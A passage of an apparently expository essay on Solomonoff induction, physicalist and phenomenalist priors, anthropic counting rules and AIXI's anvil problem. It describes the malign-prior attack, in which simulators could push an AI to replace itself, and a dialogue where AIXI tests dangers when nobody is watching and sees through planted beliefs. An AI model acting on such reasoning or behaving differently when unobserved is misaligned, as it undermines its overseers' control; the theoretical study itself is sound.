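Their other answer also applies to forecasters. Solomonoff induction quickly eliminates the vast majority of hypotheses, which predict badly, but evidence that separates the few good ones may arrive slowly, and the errors can be "rare but important". A 500-bit handicap corresponds to a fairly modest number of mistakes, but it also makes a hypothesis 2^500 times less probable. A cautious learner might make a forecast only when all its remaining hypotheses agree. To be sure of keeping the true one, it would have to keep every hypothesis up to 2^500 times less probable than the most probable one.

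The fourth row of the table shows why timing matters. The limit on log loss applies only to the total, so a reasoner could lose it all at once. It could lose a thousand bits over a thousand coin tosses, or on one forecast that gives probability 2^(−1000) to what actually happens. In the second case, the reasoner is practically certain of something false when it makes that forecast. If it then takes an irreversible step, such as deleting its own program, the evidence that would have corrected it comes too late. The retort is therefore right about average performance, but it doesn't rule out one bad forecast when a great deal depends on it.

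### Free, charged and fixed locating maps

The physicalist's forecasts depend on how the prior treats locating maps. Suppose first that the prior ignores the complexity of the maps and counts only that of the world. Hutter's All-a-Carte universe then gets more weight than real physics, and the forecasts become useless. A map exists for each of the 2^n possible observation strings of length n. If every string gets the same weight, the next bit always has probability 1/2, however regular the past has been.

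If the physicalist prior penalizes maps by length, as in Hutter's complete theories, it penalizes the bridge about as much as the phenomenalist prior does. The rival hypotheses also return. One of the maps that ignore the world outputs pixels that usually keep their last value. Another reports the camera's pixels faithfully until they all go black, then outputs something else. This second map needs the same sort of 20-bit clause as before and leaves the fine-structure constant alone, but its forecast of what the AI will see after the towel is just as strange. Putting worlds into the hypotheses therefore does not solve the problem of privilege if the maps remain open-ended.

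Kosoy and Appel make a parallel point about values. If every physical theory included a map from its states to the things an agent cares about, such as paperclips, then a rule that the fine-structure constant doubles when all the paperclips are red would add little complexity.

The remaining option is to fix the map in advance. Every hypothesis then uses the same map, so the map's length cancels out and no longer counts against real physics. A hypothesis that treats blackouts as special has to include the exception in its physics. Infra-Bayesian physicalism does roughly this. The agent knows its own source code, looks for places in each hypothetical world where that code is running, and expects to see the inputs that the code receives there. Kosoy and Appel estimate that a hypothesis on which the agent sees black forever after the towel would take extra bits roughly equal to the length of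 the agent's source code.

The fixed rule still contains the agent's source code, so the bits needed to describe that code still matter. Kosoy and Appel say that for an agent that cares only about its own experiences, their prior can be rewritten as a peculiar prior over observations, but that specifying it would involve the code. If the code takes up a megabyte, the constant *a* could be around eight million bits. The Solomonoff prior still dominates the rewritten prior, but may need that much evidence before its predictions are as good. Conversely, they find that an intelligent physicalist agent gives a very low prior probability to a world with a sharp boundary between agent and environment. Fixing the map therefore moves the extra bits from individual hypotheses to the difference between the two priors, which can lead to different early forecasts.

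It is unclear how much an agent gains this way. Kosoy and Appel expect faster learning but have not proved it, and they list finding a natural Solomonoff-style prior for physicalist hypotheses as an open problem. Their hypotheses also have to relate physics to computation. Kosoy told Filan that the agent starts with an uninformative prior about that relation and narrows it down with evidence, so it may still need some of the extra evidence that learning a bridge would require. She also said that some phenomenalist agents might discover physicalism themselves if they had a computer that could run short versions of their own code.

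If a fixed map is wrong, no evidence can correct it, which is why Bensinger wanted bridge hypotheses to be revisable. Searching for source code avoids part of this problem, since the same code can run on new hardware, but the agent still has to be right about its code. Kosoy and Appel leave the problem of uncertainty about the code for future work.

### Worlds built to be easy to locate

A prior that penalizes long maps from world to observations favors any world that makes its observers easy to find. Kosoy credits Paul Christiano with the argument that someone could exploit this deliberately. The inhabitants of a universe with simple laws might want to influence ours. They could work out that an AI somewhere is using a simplicity prior, simulate what it sees, and write the results into some physical feature that is easy to specify, like the spins of certain electrons. A hypothesis that reads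 the AI's observations off those spins needs only a short map, whereas the true hypothesis needs a long one that ends in the pixels of a camera.

If the shortcut saves 100 bits overall, the simulation is 2^100 (about 10³⁰) times as probable as the real world. The simulators copy the AI's real observations faithfully until they choose to depart from reality, so the evidence before then doesn't change those odds. In Kosoy's example, the simulation hypothesis then predicts something wonderful if the AI replaces itself with a different program and something horrible if it refuses. The prediction turns out to be false, which refutes the hypothesis, but by then the AI has replaced itself. Filan adds that if the threat were terrible enough, an AI would never deviate, so it would never find out that the threat was empty.

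*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* makes clear that much depends on what the other universe is like. The simulation is the simpler hypothesis only if specifying the other universe's laws, how to find the output, and which AI is targeted takes fewer bits in total than specifying our laws and the true bridge. If the simulators divide their effort equally among 2^50 possible targets, specifying any one of them takes 50 bits, which would halve a 100-bit advantage. Nobody knows these quantities, so the factor of 2^100 is only an illustration of the danger.

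Some people deny that this is an attack, since if an ideal prior puts most of its weight on being in a simulation, perhaps we should believe that we are in one. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes how its writer partly abandoned this view, on the ground that Solomonoff induction has no built-in bias towards hypotheses in which an agent is computing it. *Summary of the Acausal Attack Issue for AIXI* concerns Hutter's ideal agent, which uses the Solomonoff prior to choose its actions. Its writer also at first doubted both the danger and Kosoy's view that the attack works through the bridge.

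Kosoy gives another reason for not deferring to the prior. An AI and its user may have the same evidence, but each one's phenomenalist prior starts from its own inputs, so their priors differ. The AI may conclude that it is in a simulation while the user has no reason to. Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree, but has no proof.

This argument applies to a physicalist who penalizes longer maps as much as to a phenomenalist. The simulators' universe is a possible world, and the map that reads off their output is short. A fixed map removes this advantage, because the AI's code runs in both the real world and the simulation, and neither gets extra weight for being easy to read. Kosoy and Appel accept that attacks remain possible. They claim only that the malign hypotheses would no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one, so an agent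 could perhaps protect itself by requiring its leading hypotheses to agree.

### Bridge length and consciousness

If shorter bridges deserve more weight, so should shorter theories about which physical states are experiences. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* (SI is Solomonoff induction), posted on LessWrong on 30 November 2025, develops this idea from a talk by the blogger cube_flipper. Computationalism is the view that what it is like to be a brain depends only on the computations the brain carries out, so a perfect digital simulation would have the same experiences. The post uses "physicalism" for the opposing view that experience is some fairly simple physical phenomenon, such as activity in the brain's electromagnetic field. Physicalism in this sense is a theory of consciousness and does not follow from having a physicalist prior. Kosoy and Appel, for example, combine a physicalist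 prior with a computationalist view of value.

The argument splits the locating map into a "phenomenal bridge", which takes any region of space-time and outputs what it is like to be that region, and a pointer, which specifies which region is you. Field theories and computationalist theories of consciousness both fit the evidence so far, so the length of the bridge decides between them. A field theory's bridge has to pick out a pattern in the field. A computationalist's bridge must also interpret the physical state as a computation, which can involve many layers, from electrical components up through logic gates, machine code and programming languages to applications. Each layer adds bits, so Solomonoff induction should favour the field theory.

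The post's author does not accept the conclusion. They suspect there is a short general definition of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation, which would cover all the layers. But they admit that nobody has produced one, that it might be uncomputable, and that it would still have to be shorter than the field theory's bridge.

One proposed test is to alter a brain so that its field changes but its computations do not. cube_flipper expects the experience to change, and the author expects it not to. The author doubts the experiment would settle the matter, because a defender of the field theory could say the subject is mistaken about their own experience. Since the computations stay the same, both theories also predict the same memories and reports. Their predictions about the next observation differ only if observations include felt differences that the subject can neither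 remember nor report.

The comments on *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* mostly attack how the argument counts bits. One commenter imagines a person who keeps moving to new hardware while running the same program. Unlike the computationalist theory, the field theory would need a new clause for each kind of hardware. The author sympathises but notes that a field theorist would expect the experiences to change, so the commenter is assuming what needs to be proved. The commenter also asks how to encode experience in bits. If the code records every quantum fluctuation, a theory of consciousness has to account for thermal noise, which seems unfair to computationalism.

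Another commenter objects that the bridge is part of our description of the world, not part of the world itself, so its length is no evidence either way. On this view, the rival theories make the same empirical predictions, and only philosophical argument can decide between them. A third commenter suggests that if the facts about experience follow necessarily from physics, the bridge should not count towards the program's length. This may be right about the world, but a program that predicts observations still has to output them. For example, arithmetic determines every digit of π, but a program that prints only the millionth digit still has to specify which digit to print.

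The bluntest commenter calls the dispute "all arbitrary ethics" and says that bringing in complexity lets epistemology "bleed into your values". That seems fair for the altered brain, where no record could show who was right. It does not fit the towel, because the next camera frame will show whether anything strange has happened.

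## What should an agent expect to see if it is copied?

An agent that may have copies can know everything about its world and still not know what it will see next, because it doesn't know which copy it is. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty. To deal with it, a physicalist needs a counting rule, which determines how the number of matching observers in a world affects that world's probability. Different counting rules give different forecasts, but a phenomenalist can reproduce the forecasts of any rule whose probabilities sum to one.

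Suppose an agent wakes in a closed room and knows how it got there. Someone tossed a fair coin. On heads, one observer woke, and it will see a green wall when its door opens. On tails, three identical observers woke in identical rooms, and two will see a red wall and one a green wall. How probable is it that the agent will see a red wall?

### Why a complete theory gives no forecast

Suppose the agent also learns that the coin landed tails. It now has a full description of its world, in which there is red outside rooms 1 and 2 and green outside room 3. It still needs a probability for being in each room to forecast the colour outside its own room.

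The physicists Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, argue that cosmologists are in the same position. In a large enough universe, everything humanity has ever recorded probably exists in exact duplicate somewhere else, and the duplicates may go on to observe different things. A physical theory gives what they call third-person predictions, about what the universe contains. A prediction of what "we" will see is a first-person prediction, and it requires a further assumption, the xerographic distribution (xerography is photocopying). This assigns a probability ξ_A to our being the copy at location A. The probability that we will observe q is then

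P(q) = Σ ξ_A·[the probability that the copy at A observes q].

In the earlier notation, ξ is P(L given W), the physicalist's probability for each locating map in a given world. If ξ is uniform over the three rooms, the probability of red is 2/3. If ξ gives room 3 a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, the probability of red is 1/2, even though the description of the rooms is the same.

Quantum mechanics cannot supply ξ, even though it already deals in probabilities. Srednicki and Hartle (2010) show this in *The Xerographic Distribution* with a universe that is entirely classical and deterministic. The theory of that universe fixes the future of every copy but still doesn't identify which copy we are, so the missing probabilities have nothing to do with quantum chance.

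The problem also affects how evidence bears on theories. *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (Bostrom 2002) notes that a black hole has a tiny but positive chance of emitting any physical object, including a brain in any state. If there are infinitely many black holes, every possible human observation occurs somewhere. Suppose the cosmic background radiation has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin according to one theory and 3.1 according to another. Under both theories, someone observes 2.7 with probability one, even if it is only a deluded brain, so the fact that someone observed 2.7 doesn't favour either. Bostrom explains how cosmologists can still test such theories by taking the evidence to be that *we* observe 2.7. Far more observers do so under the first theory than under the second, so if we reason as though we were a random sample of observers, our reading supports the first.

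In a model by Srednicki and Hartle, how strongly an observation supports a theory depends on which group of observers we assume we are typical of. A universe goes through many cycles, each either red or blue. One theory makes all the cycles red, and the other makes only some of them red. Suppose there are 100 cycles, each with a 0.2 chance of containing an observer, and the second theory makes 50 of them red. Under both theories, someone almost certainly sees red. If we are typical of all observers, seeing red favours the all-red theory by 2 to 1. But if we are typical only of observers who have our data, we were bound to see red, so the observation favours neither theory.

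### Self-sampling and self-indication

Two well-known counting rules are the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA). SSA is Bostrom's principle that observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers in their reference class, the group they count themselves among. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) describes SSA as giving each world its ordinary probability, then choosing an observer at random within it. SIA first multiplies each world's probability by its number of observers, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Observers in the same world then share its probability equally, as under SSA.

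| Rule | Heads, green | Tails, first red | Tails, second red | Tails, green | Red in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Self-indication | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The rules also give different probabilities for the coin if the agent sees green. Heads then has a probability of 3/4 under self-sampling and 1/2 under self-indication. If the agent sees red, tails is certain under both rules.

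The two rules agree in some cases. In Bostrom's illustration, God creates three people and gives black beards to two of them if a coin lands heads, or to one if it lands tails. Someone who finds they have a black beard should give heads a probability of 2/3. Self-indication gives the same answer because the number of people is the same either way.

The main argument for self-sampling is that the agent learns nothing new by waking. It knew that someone would wake whichever way the coin landed, so it has no reason to change its credence from 1/2. The same argument supports the "halfer" answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether a woman wakes once or twice.

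Critics of self-sampling object that the reference class can be arbitrary. Suppose the tails building also contains seven caretakers, who know that they are caretakers. If the reference class includes them, the agent is one of ten observers on tails, and finding that it is not a caretaker is evidence for heads. The probability of heads rises to 10/13, and the probability of red falls from 1/3 to 2/13. Under self-indication, the probability of red stays at 1/2 whether or not the reference class includes the caretakers.

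Under self-sampling, the probability of red also depends on coins tossed elsewhere. If a second, independent run takes place in another galaxy, and all its observers belong to the reference class, the probability is 5/12. With more and more runs it approaches 1/2, because the fraction of observers who see red then hardly varies between possible worlds. Olum (2000) similarly objects, in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, that whether extraterrestrial civilisations exist in regions that can never affect us shouldn't change our expectations about our own future.

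Olum argues mainly against the doomsday argument, which self-sampling seems to support. Some 60 billion humans have been born so far. Suppose the eventual total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. A random human is 1,000 times as likely to have our place in the birth order if the total is 200 billion. Someone who gave that total a probability of only 1 per cent should therefore raise it to about 91 per cent. Self-indication cancels this shift exactly, because it first multiplies the odds of the larger total by 1,000.

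Self-sampling can also seem to give people strange powers. In another of Olum's examples, a nearby star has a 90 per cent chance of exploding, and humanity resolves to colonise space only if the star explodes. If colonisation would make the total population 1,000 times larger, self-sampling lowers the probability of an explosion to about 0.9 per cent, even if the star has already exploded and its light hasn't reached us yet.

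Olum argues for self-indication on the grounds that we should treat possible observers as we treat actual ones. Suppose an experimenter has a large pool of volunteers and flips a coin to decide whether to draw ten or a thousand of them at random. A volunteer who is drawn should give the larger number a probability of 0.99, because being drawn was 100 times as likely if the experimenter drew a thousand. If the experimenter had promised to include that volunteer either way, the probability would be 1/2, but only a few volunteers could have had such a promise. Olum thinks coming into existence is like the random draw, since nobody was guaranteed to exist. His argument seems weaker for copies of an existing agent, which may all remember being told that they would wake whatever happened.

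He also notes that self-sampling produces a sudden jump in probability. Suppose a coin toss creates ten billion people on tails and N people on heads. Under self-sampling, the probability of heads is 1/2 whenever N is at least one, but zero when N is zero. Under self-indication, the probability falls smoothly as N decreases.

The standard objection to self-indication is the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković imagine physicists choosing between two equally good theories, one with a trillion trillion observers and one with a trillion trillion trillion. Before they run a decisive experiment, a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because the second theory is a trillion times as likely as the first. Bostrom and Ćirković consider this close to a refutation of self-indication.

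Olum accepts the philosopher's reasoning but suggests that very large universes may be improbable to begin with. He gives the analogy of a stranger who asks for a dollar and promises to pay you ten tomorrow. Raising the promise to ten million doesn't make you hand over the dollar, so you must find larger promises less credible. Bostrom and Ćirković reply that a theory is simple in the scientific sense if it makes few assumptions, not that it posits little matter, and that cosmologists have no aversion to large universes. They also describe two theories that agree on the size of the universe but differ a trillionfold in how densely observers populate it, so a penalty on size doesn't change the theories' relative probability. If an experiment with a one-in-a-million error rate favours the sparse theory, the philosopher still gives that theory a probability of only one in a million.

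*How to Select Observers* (2020) distinguishes two situations that are easy to confuse in the thought experiment. If both theories hold, each in its own region of one universe, an observer is more likely to be in the crowded region. But the number of observers should not affect our choice between the theories if only one of them is true. This is a reasonable explanation of why the philosopher seems presumptuous, though someone who accepts Olum's argument about possible observers will deny that the two situations should be treated differently.

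### UDASSA

A third approach, UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption"), uses description length instead of counting. Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* builds on ideas from Wei Dai, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Max Tegmark. The universal distribution gives simpler strings more weight, as the Solomonoff prior does. The absolute self-selection assumption applies to observer-moments, which are slices of experience too short to contain any noticeable change. Finney proposes that you should regard your present moment as a draw from all observer-moments, weighted by the universal distribution.

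Finney suspects that most of a moment's weight comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that selects the observer. These correspond to Hutter's q and s. Even exact copies add weight, because each gives the second part another way to produce the same output.

Suppose the heads and tails universes in the coin case take equally many bits to describe. The weight UDASSA gives to moments in which an observer sees red, relative to moments in which one sees green, then depends on how the selecting program finds an observer.

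| How the program selects an observer | Extra bits on heads | Extra bits for each observer on tails | Probability of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of equal length for all four observers | None | None | 1/2 |
| Search for a match, then choose at random | None | About 1.58 | 1/3 |
| Search for a match, then add a two-bit label if there are several | None | 2 | 2/7 |
| The same, but with labels 0 for green and 10 and 11 for red | None | 1 for green, 2 for each red | 1/4 |

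The first row matches self-indication and the second matches self-sampling. A real universal machine runs all these programs and many more, so the answer is an average weighted toward the shortest programs.

According to the LessWrong post *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher*, if a coin toss decides whether an agent is duplicated, specifying one of the copies takes one more bit than specifying the uncopied agent. The agent therefore has a 1/2 chance of being uncopied and a 1/4 chance of being each copy, as under self-sampling. The same reasoning blocks the presumptuous philosopher's inference that a universe is more likely because it contains more copies. Picking out one copy among a trillion takes about 40 bits, which divides each copy's weight by roughly a trillion and cancels the effect of having a trillion of them. A commenter replies that this depends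 on the surroundings. A lone human among paperclips is easy to find by searching, so if the human is copied, specifying one copy takes an extra bit. In a universe full of interesting things, the shortest way to pick someone out may be by coordinates. Each copy's coordinates are then about as long as the uncopied original's, so all three get about equal weight and the chance of having been copied is about 2/3.

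Paul Christiano defended UDASSA partly because it avoids having to decide when one observer becomes two. For example, a simulated person might run on a computer two atoms thick, which someone then slices into two computers, each one atom thick. If the number of observers doubles, it should double at some particular moment, but every choice of moment looks arbitrary. Christiano answers that two equally short descriptions already point to the person before the cut, one through each layer of atoms, so the total weight never changes. He accepts that the thicker computer counts for twice as much as either thin one.

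The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that this assumes programs that pick out atoms. A program that picks out whole computers would find one computer before the cut and two afterwards. Nobody knows which kind of program is shortest, so Carlsmith doubts that anyone knows what UDASSA implies even in simple cases.

Carlsmith also finds some of UDASSA's likely implications hard to believe. Suppose a million identical people are in numbered rooms and the program identifies them by number. In binary, room 1 takes one digit and room 10 takes four. On the machine he uses as an example, each extra digit divides the weight by three, so you would be 27 times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10. He calls this "soul magnetism", since nothing about the people explains why you should expect so strongly to be one rather than another. Someone who doesn't know the shortest program could spread their credence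 evenly over the rooms, but the forecast would then come from the even spread rather than from UDASSA.

### Counting rules and forms of prior

Each of these rules gives red and green probabilities that sum to one, so each induces a prior that a phenomenalist can adopt, with red at 1/3, 1/2 or 2/7. The same is true of longer sequences, as long as the rule assigns them consistent probabilities. Two physicalists with different counting rules disagree about the next colour, but each agrees with a phenomenalist who has adopted their induced prior. Their disagreement therefore comes from the counting rules rather than the form of the prior.

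An agent that starts from observations still has to choose a rule. The Solomonoff prior gives its own forecast for the coin case, but the choice of universal machine affects which locating programs are shortest, and a difference of a few bits in their lengths is enough to change the forecast. The presumptuous philosopher's factor of a trillion corresponds to about 40 bits, which is much larger but still within what dominance allows.

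Evidence can favour one counting rule over another because the rules lead to different predictions. Srednicki and Hartle illustrate this with Boltzmann brains, which form by chance fluctuation and have memories of a past that never happened. Suppose a theory predicts one ordinary observer and a million Boltzmann brains, all with our data. Under a uniform ξ, we should expect the next few seconds to be chaotic. If the world stays orderly, the theory with a uniform ξ gave that outcome a probability of about one in a million, a loss of about 20 bits. The same theory with a ξ that excludes Boltzmann brains gave it a high probability.

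Srednicki and Hartle are willing to reject the uniform ξ to keep the theory, while other physicists keep the uniform ξ and reject the theory. Both responses predict an orderly future, so observing more order can't help us choose between them. Srednicki and Hartle call excluding Boltzmann brains a working assumption, arguing that someone who believed they were such a brain would have no reason to trust the evidence for the theory.

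As another test, suppose that each day every agent goes through its own version of the coin experiment, and all the resulting observers continue to the next day with their memories. Over 100 days, one agent applies self-indication afresh each morning and expects red with probability 1/2, while another applies self-sampling and expects red with probability 1/3. Seeing red 50 times favors the 1/2 forecast by about 360 to 1, and seeing it 33 times favors the 1/3 forecast by about the same ratio.

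Both kinds of observer will probably exist if enough agents take part. If we count everyone equally at the end, most will have seen red on about half the days. If we instead follow one line of descent, choosing a coin result and then an observer each day, we should expect red on about a third of them. Each observer can tell from its own record which forecast has worked better, but we need a counting rule to decide whose record is typical.

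### Infinite numbers of observers

A phenomenalist can copy a counting rule only if it yields probabilities that sum to one, and infinity can prevent this in two ways.

The first can happen even if every possible world is finite. Suppose world *n* has probability 2^(−n) and contains 4^n observers, all of whom will see red if *n* is odd and green if *n* is even. Self-sampling gives red a probability of 2/3, the sum of the odd worlds' probabilities (1/2, 1/8, 1/32 and so on). Self-indication multiplies each world's probability by its number of observers, giving weights of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which have an infinite sum. If we include only the worlds up to some large *n* and rescale, red gets 1/3 when *n* is even and about 2/3 when *n* is odd. The fraction doesn't converge as we include more worlds, so self-indication gives no forecast for a phenomenalist to copy.

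A simplicity prior over worlds makes this problem hard to avoid, because a short program can generate a world with an enormous number of observers. A number like 2^(2^100) takes few bits to describe, and the penalty for those bits is tiny compared with the number. Self-indication therefore can't be combined with description-length weights over all computable worlds unless something limits how fast the populations grow.

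The second problem arises within a single infinite world. Self-sampling requires equal weights for all its observers, but those weights add up to infinity, as they did for the endless row of cells. Suppose the observers also stand in an endless row and see red, red, green in a repeating pattern. If we count along the row, red's share is 2/3. But there are infinitely many observers of each kind, so we can also list them alternately, one who sees red and then one who sees green, and red's share becomes 1/2.

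Bostrom sets such cases aside by assuming a finite number of observers. *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (2016) notes that Srednicki and Hartle's method for comparing theories likewise assumes a finite number of locations. Srednicki and Hartle extend their results to infinite universes in which the fractions of red and blue regions are well defined. Cosmologists call the problem of defining such fractions the measure problem. Solving it would make a uniform ξ well defined, but would not show that the uniform ξ is the right one.

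Another difficulty with self-indication, as *Is Many Likelier than Few?* observes, is that it makes any universe with infinitely many observers infinitely more likely than any finite one. The presumptuous philosopher would then be certain that the universe is infinite before anyone had made any astronomical observations.

Christiano counts the ability to handle infinite worlds among UDASSA's advantages. As with the cells, distant observers need longer addresses, which keeps the sum of the weights finite. But the forecasts depend on how addresses are assigned. If the *n*th observer in the endless row has a weight of 2^(−n), red has probability 6/7, although the pattern is two-thirds red throughout. Starting the numbering one place later lowers the probability to 5/7. A phenomenalist can match either forecast, since both are well defined, but UDASSA provides no reason here to prefer one starting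 point to the other.

### Splitting over time

Wei Dai, who originated UDASSA and later gave it up, raises a different problem. If someone copies you at time 0 and copies the copy at time 1, there are three of you at time 2. Should you expect to be the original with probability 1/2 or 1/3? UDASSA assigns a weight to each observer-moment, but it has no rule connecting a moment at time 0 with the moments that follow it. On a strict reading, nobody remains the original or becomes a copy, so the question has no answer. Finney acknowledges a related difficulty when he asks whether you are first one information object and then another.

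The missing connection affects forecasts. Suppose that at time 2 the original's door opens onto green and the two copies' doors open onto red. There are at least three ways to assign a probability to seeing green.

A locating map could follow the agent through time, using one bit at each split to record which branch to take. The original then has probability 1/2 and each copy has 1/4. The second split divides only the copy's share, so green has probability 1/2 throughout.

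Alternatively, the agent could count the observers that exist at the time. It would then be the original with probability 1/2 between the two splits and 1/3 after the second. Its forecast for green changes even though it has noticed nothing in between, so the change isn't an update on evidence.

The agent could avoid the change by counting complete histories. There are three, so green has probability 1/3 from the start. But then the agent's probability of being the original depends on copying that hasn't happened yet. If someone plans to go on copying the copy until there are 999 copies, that probability is 1/1000 even before the further copying begins. This resembles Olum's exploding star, where a plan for the future changed the probability of something already settled.

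Dai's objection applies only to physicalist priors that assign probabilities to separate moments. A locating map that outputs a whole observation sequence has to trace an agent through each split, so it already includes a rule for connecting moments. The first and third methods both produce probabilities for whole sequences, and a phenomenalist could adopt either set. The Solomonoff prior also gives a probability of seeing green, because we can divide the probability of the extended sequence by that of the past without deciding which copy is "you". Müller's theory makes its own predictions for duplicated observers, because it starts from the probabilities of the next observation.

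## What do the two priors say about the agent's own death?

Destroying an agent can leave no observer who shares its past, and so no next observation to predict. A physicalist can describe this easily, because the world continues but the locating map picks out no observer in it, unless a copy or simulation of the agent is running elsewhere. It is less clear how a phenomenalist, whose hypotheses are only about observations, could expect those observations to end.

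### The anvil problem

The standard example uses AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which applies the Solomonoff prior to the observations and rewards that would follow from each of its possible actions. At every step, it takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward. Bensinger imagines that someone builds AIXI, rewards it for scientific discoveries and lets it design its own experiments, and that AIXI then drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens.

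Bensinger defends this diagnosis in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between Rob, who speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. According to Rob, AIXI cannot expect to die, because every hypothesis it considers is a program that goes on sending it inputs. AIXI can learn how its computer works and predict that an anvil would flatten the computer, but this only changes which inputs it expects next. It might expect to go on seeing the lab, or to see it more clearly once the anvil has knocked the camera lens out of the way.

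Rob has seen other people die and infers that he will too, because he thinks he is the same kind of thing as they are. He argues that AIXI can't make this inference because it doesn't count itself among the objects in its model of the world.

### Teaching AIXI to fear danger

Xia first suggests that the programmers could lower AIXI's reward a little whenever it lifts the anvil or goes near a volcano. AIXI would then avoid danger without having to understand death.

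Rob objects that some dangers give no warning. An AI curing cancer can keep away from cliffs, but one that rescues climbers has to work at the edge, where one wrong movement is fatal. AIXI also learns from the training only what its programmers consider deadly, so it will ignore a threat that it expects them to miss. It may also notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button. A good Bayesian would test the cliff edge when nobody is there and find that it is no longer unpleasant.

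Small punishments also don't rule out a large reward at the bottom of the cliff. Xia proposes a series of increasing punishments to teach AIXI to expect a huge one. Rob replies that the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could ever earn, and that fear of it might dominate everything AIXI does. Xia also suggests starting AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if something destroys its body. Rob doubts that this false belief would stay confined to one subject. If AIXI is too frightened to test the belief, it may come to fear other things, and if it does test the belief, it will work out that the programmers planted it.

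Several of these objections apply to any learner. An AIXI specialist who commented anonymously on Bensinger's argument pointed out that no agent knows an anvil is dangerous before learning something relevant, and that programmers can protect AIXI at first as adults protect children. In a later discussion, someone noted that people who can't feel pain injure themselves badly, sometimes fatally. Human caution may therefore come as much from pain as from a correct theory of how minds depend on brains.

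### Death symbols and halting programs

Xia also tries to change the hypotheses. One idea is to delete every hypothesis under which good rewards continue after a sign of imminent death, but Rob points out that the programmers would need to list every such sign in terms of camera pixels. Another is to treat the end of AIXI's planning horizon as its death, but the programmers set that date in advance, and a falling anvil could destroy AIXI before then.

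A more promising proposal adds a third symbol, 2, to AIXI's inputs to represent death. The prior would exclude any program that prints a 0 or a 1 after a 2. Alternatively, the prior could include programs that halt, since a program that stops running resembles a body that stops producing experiences.

Rob agrees that both changes are easy to define, but thinks AIXI would never give the new hypotheses much probability. For any program that prints the past and then halts, a shorter one prints the same past and continues. If the instruction to halt takes 20 bits, the halting program has about a millionth of the shorter program's weight, as with the clause about blackouts, however much AIXI has already seen. Rob says that for AIXI to expect its inputs to end would be like expecting the word PINEAPPLE after a series of numbers.

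Xia replies that after seeing 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a Solomonoff reasoner would give a high probability to 2 followed by endless 0s, and that this prediction would serve just as well as a prediction of death. Rob agrees about this sequence but doubts that a real agent's history would decline in the same way. Every run of 0s that AIXI has seen was eventually followed by a 1, and every punishment ended.

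One reader described an agent that runs on several machines in different places and might lose them one by one. The machines share their data. Whenever someone destroys a machine, the agent finds that it can no longer see or act there. After several losses, the agent can explain them all with the simple rule that destroying a machine makes its inputs go blank for good. If the last machine is destroyed, the rule predicts blank inputs everywhere, like Xia's endless 0s.

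Rob could answer with his comparison of AIXI to human dualists, who accept that brain damage impairs the mind but expect the mind to escape when the whole brain dies. AIXI might make the same mistake, but it would need a more complicated rule, with an exception for the last machine. The reader's example therefore seems to refute the claim that no experience could teach AIXI to expect permanent blankness. The example does not help a robot with only one body, because that robot never experiences such a series of partial losses.

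Rob's argument also assumes that a program needs extra bits to stop printing, but whether it does depends on how it produces its output. A program might simulate the physical world, search it for the robot's sensor and print the reading. Once the anvil has crushed the sensor, the search finds nothing. Unless the program includes an instruction for that case, it searches forever and prints nothing more, so it needs extra bits to keep printing. A program that instead reads whatever is at the sensor's old coordinates would print garbage from the wreckage. Either program could be the shorter one.

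Another AIXI specialist replied to the dialogue with a related point: AIXI's hypotheses necessarily include programs with finite output, whether they halt or loop forever, and one can interpret their weight as a belief in death. The specialist estimated the initial probability of dying at time t as about 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the description length of t. They thought suitable experience could bring this probability arbitrarily close to 1, but had no proof and asked for one either way.

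### Missing mass as a chance of death

The Solomonoff prior in its usual form allows for the reasoner's observations to end, because the probabilities it assigns to the next bit can sum to less than 1. In the earlier example, the next bit was a 0 with probability 0.6 and a 1 with probability 0.3. If the missing 0.1 represents death, the reasoner gives itself a 10 per cent chance of having no next observation.

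This reading is mathematically sound. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats a semimeasure as a description of a random sequence that may stop at some finite length. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) prove that this interpretation determines exactly one ordinary probability distribution over the set of finite and infinite sequences. The probability that the sequence ends right after x is the missing mass at x. In their simplest example, the sequence has a 1/2 chance of ending before its first bit and otherwise is an infinite series of fair coin tosses, so it has a 1/4 chance of beginning with 0 and a 1/4 chance of beginning with 1.

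The dominance bound also applies to missing mass. The Solomonoff prior M is a weighted sum of semimeasures, so its missing mass is the same weighted sum of theirs. If a physicalist's induced prior has weight 2^(−a) in that sum, M's missing mass after any x is at least 2^(−a) times the physicalist's. If M(x) is also at most 2^b times the physicalist's probability of x, the phenomenalist's probability of death given x is at least 2^(−(a+b)) times the physicalist's. For example, with *a* at 3 and *b* at 2, if the physicalist gives the anvil a 0.8 chance of ending the agent's observations, the phenomenalist gives it at least 0.025.

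The phenomenalist can therefore represent death, contrary to the strongest form of Rob's claim, but a forecast of 0.025 may not be enough to keep it away from the anvil. More observations would correct such an error in other cases, but here the event that would show the forecast was too low is the agent's death, which ends its observations.

### Rewards and the wish to survive

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, work out how an agent behaves if missing mass represents death. After each action, the environment normally returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The probability of death is

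L = 1 − Σ ν(e given the history and the latest action),

where e runs over all possible percepts and ν is the environment. If no percept arrives, the agent has nothing to respond to and cannot act again.
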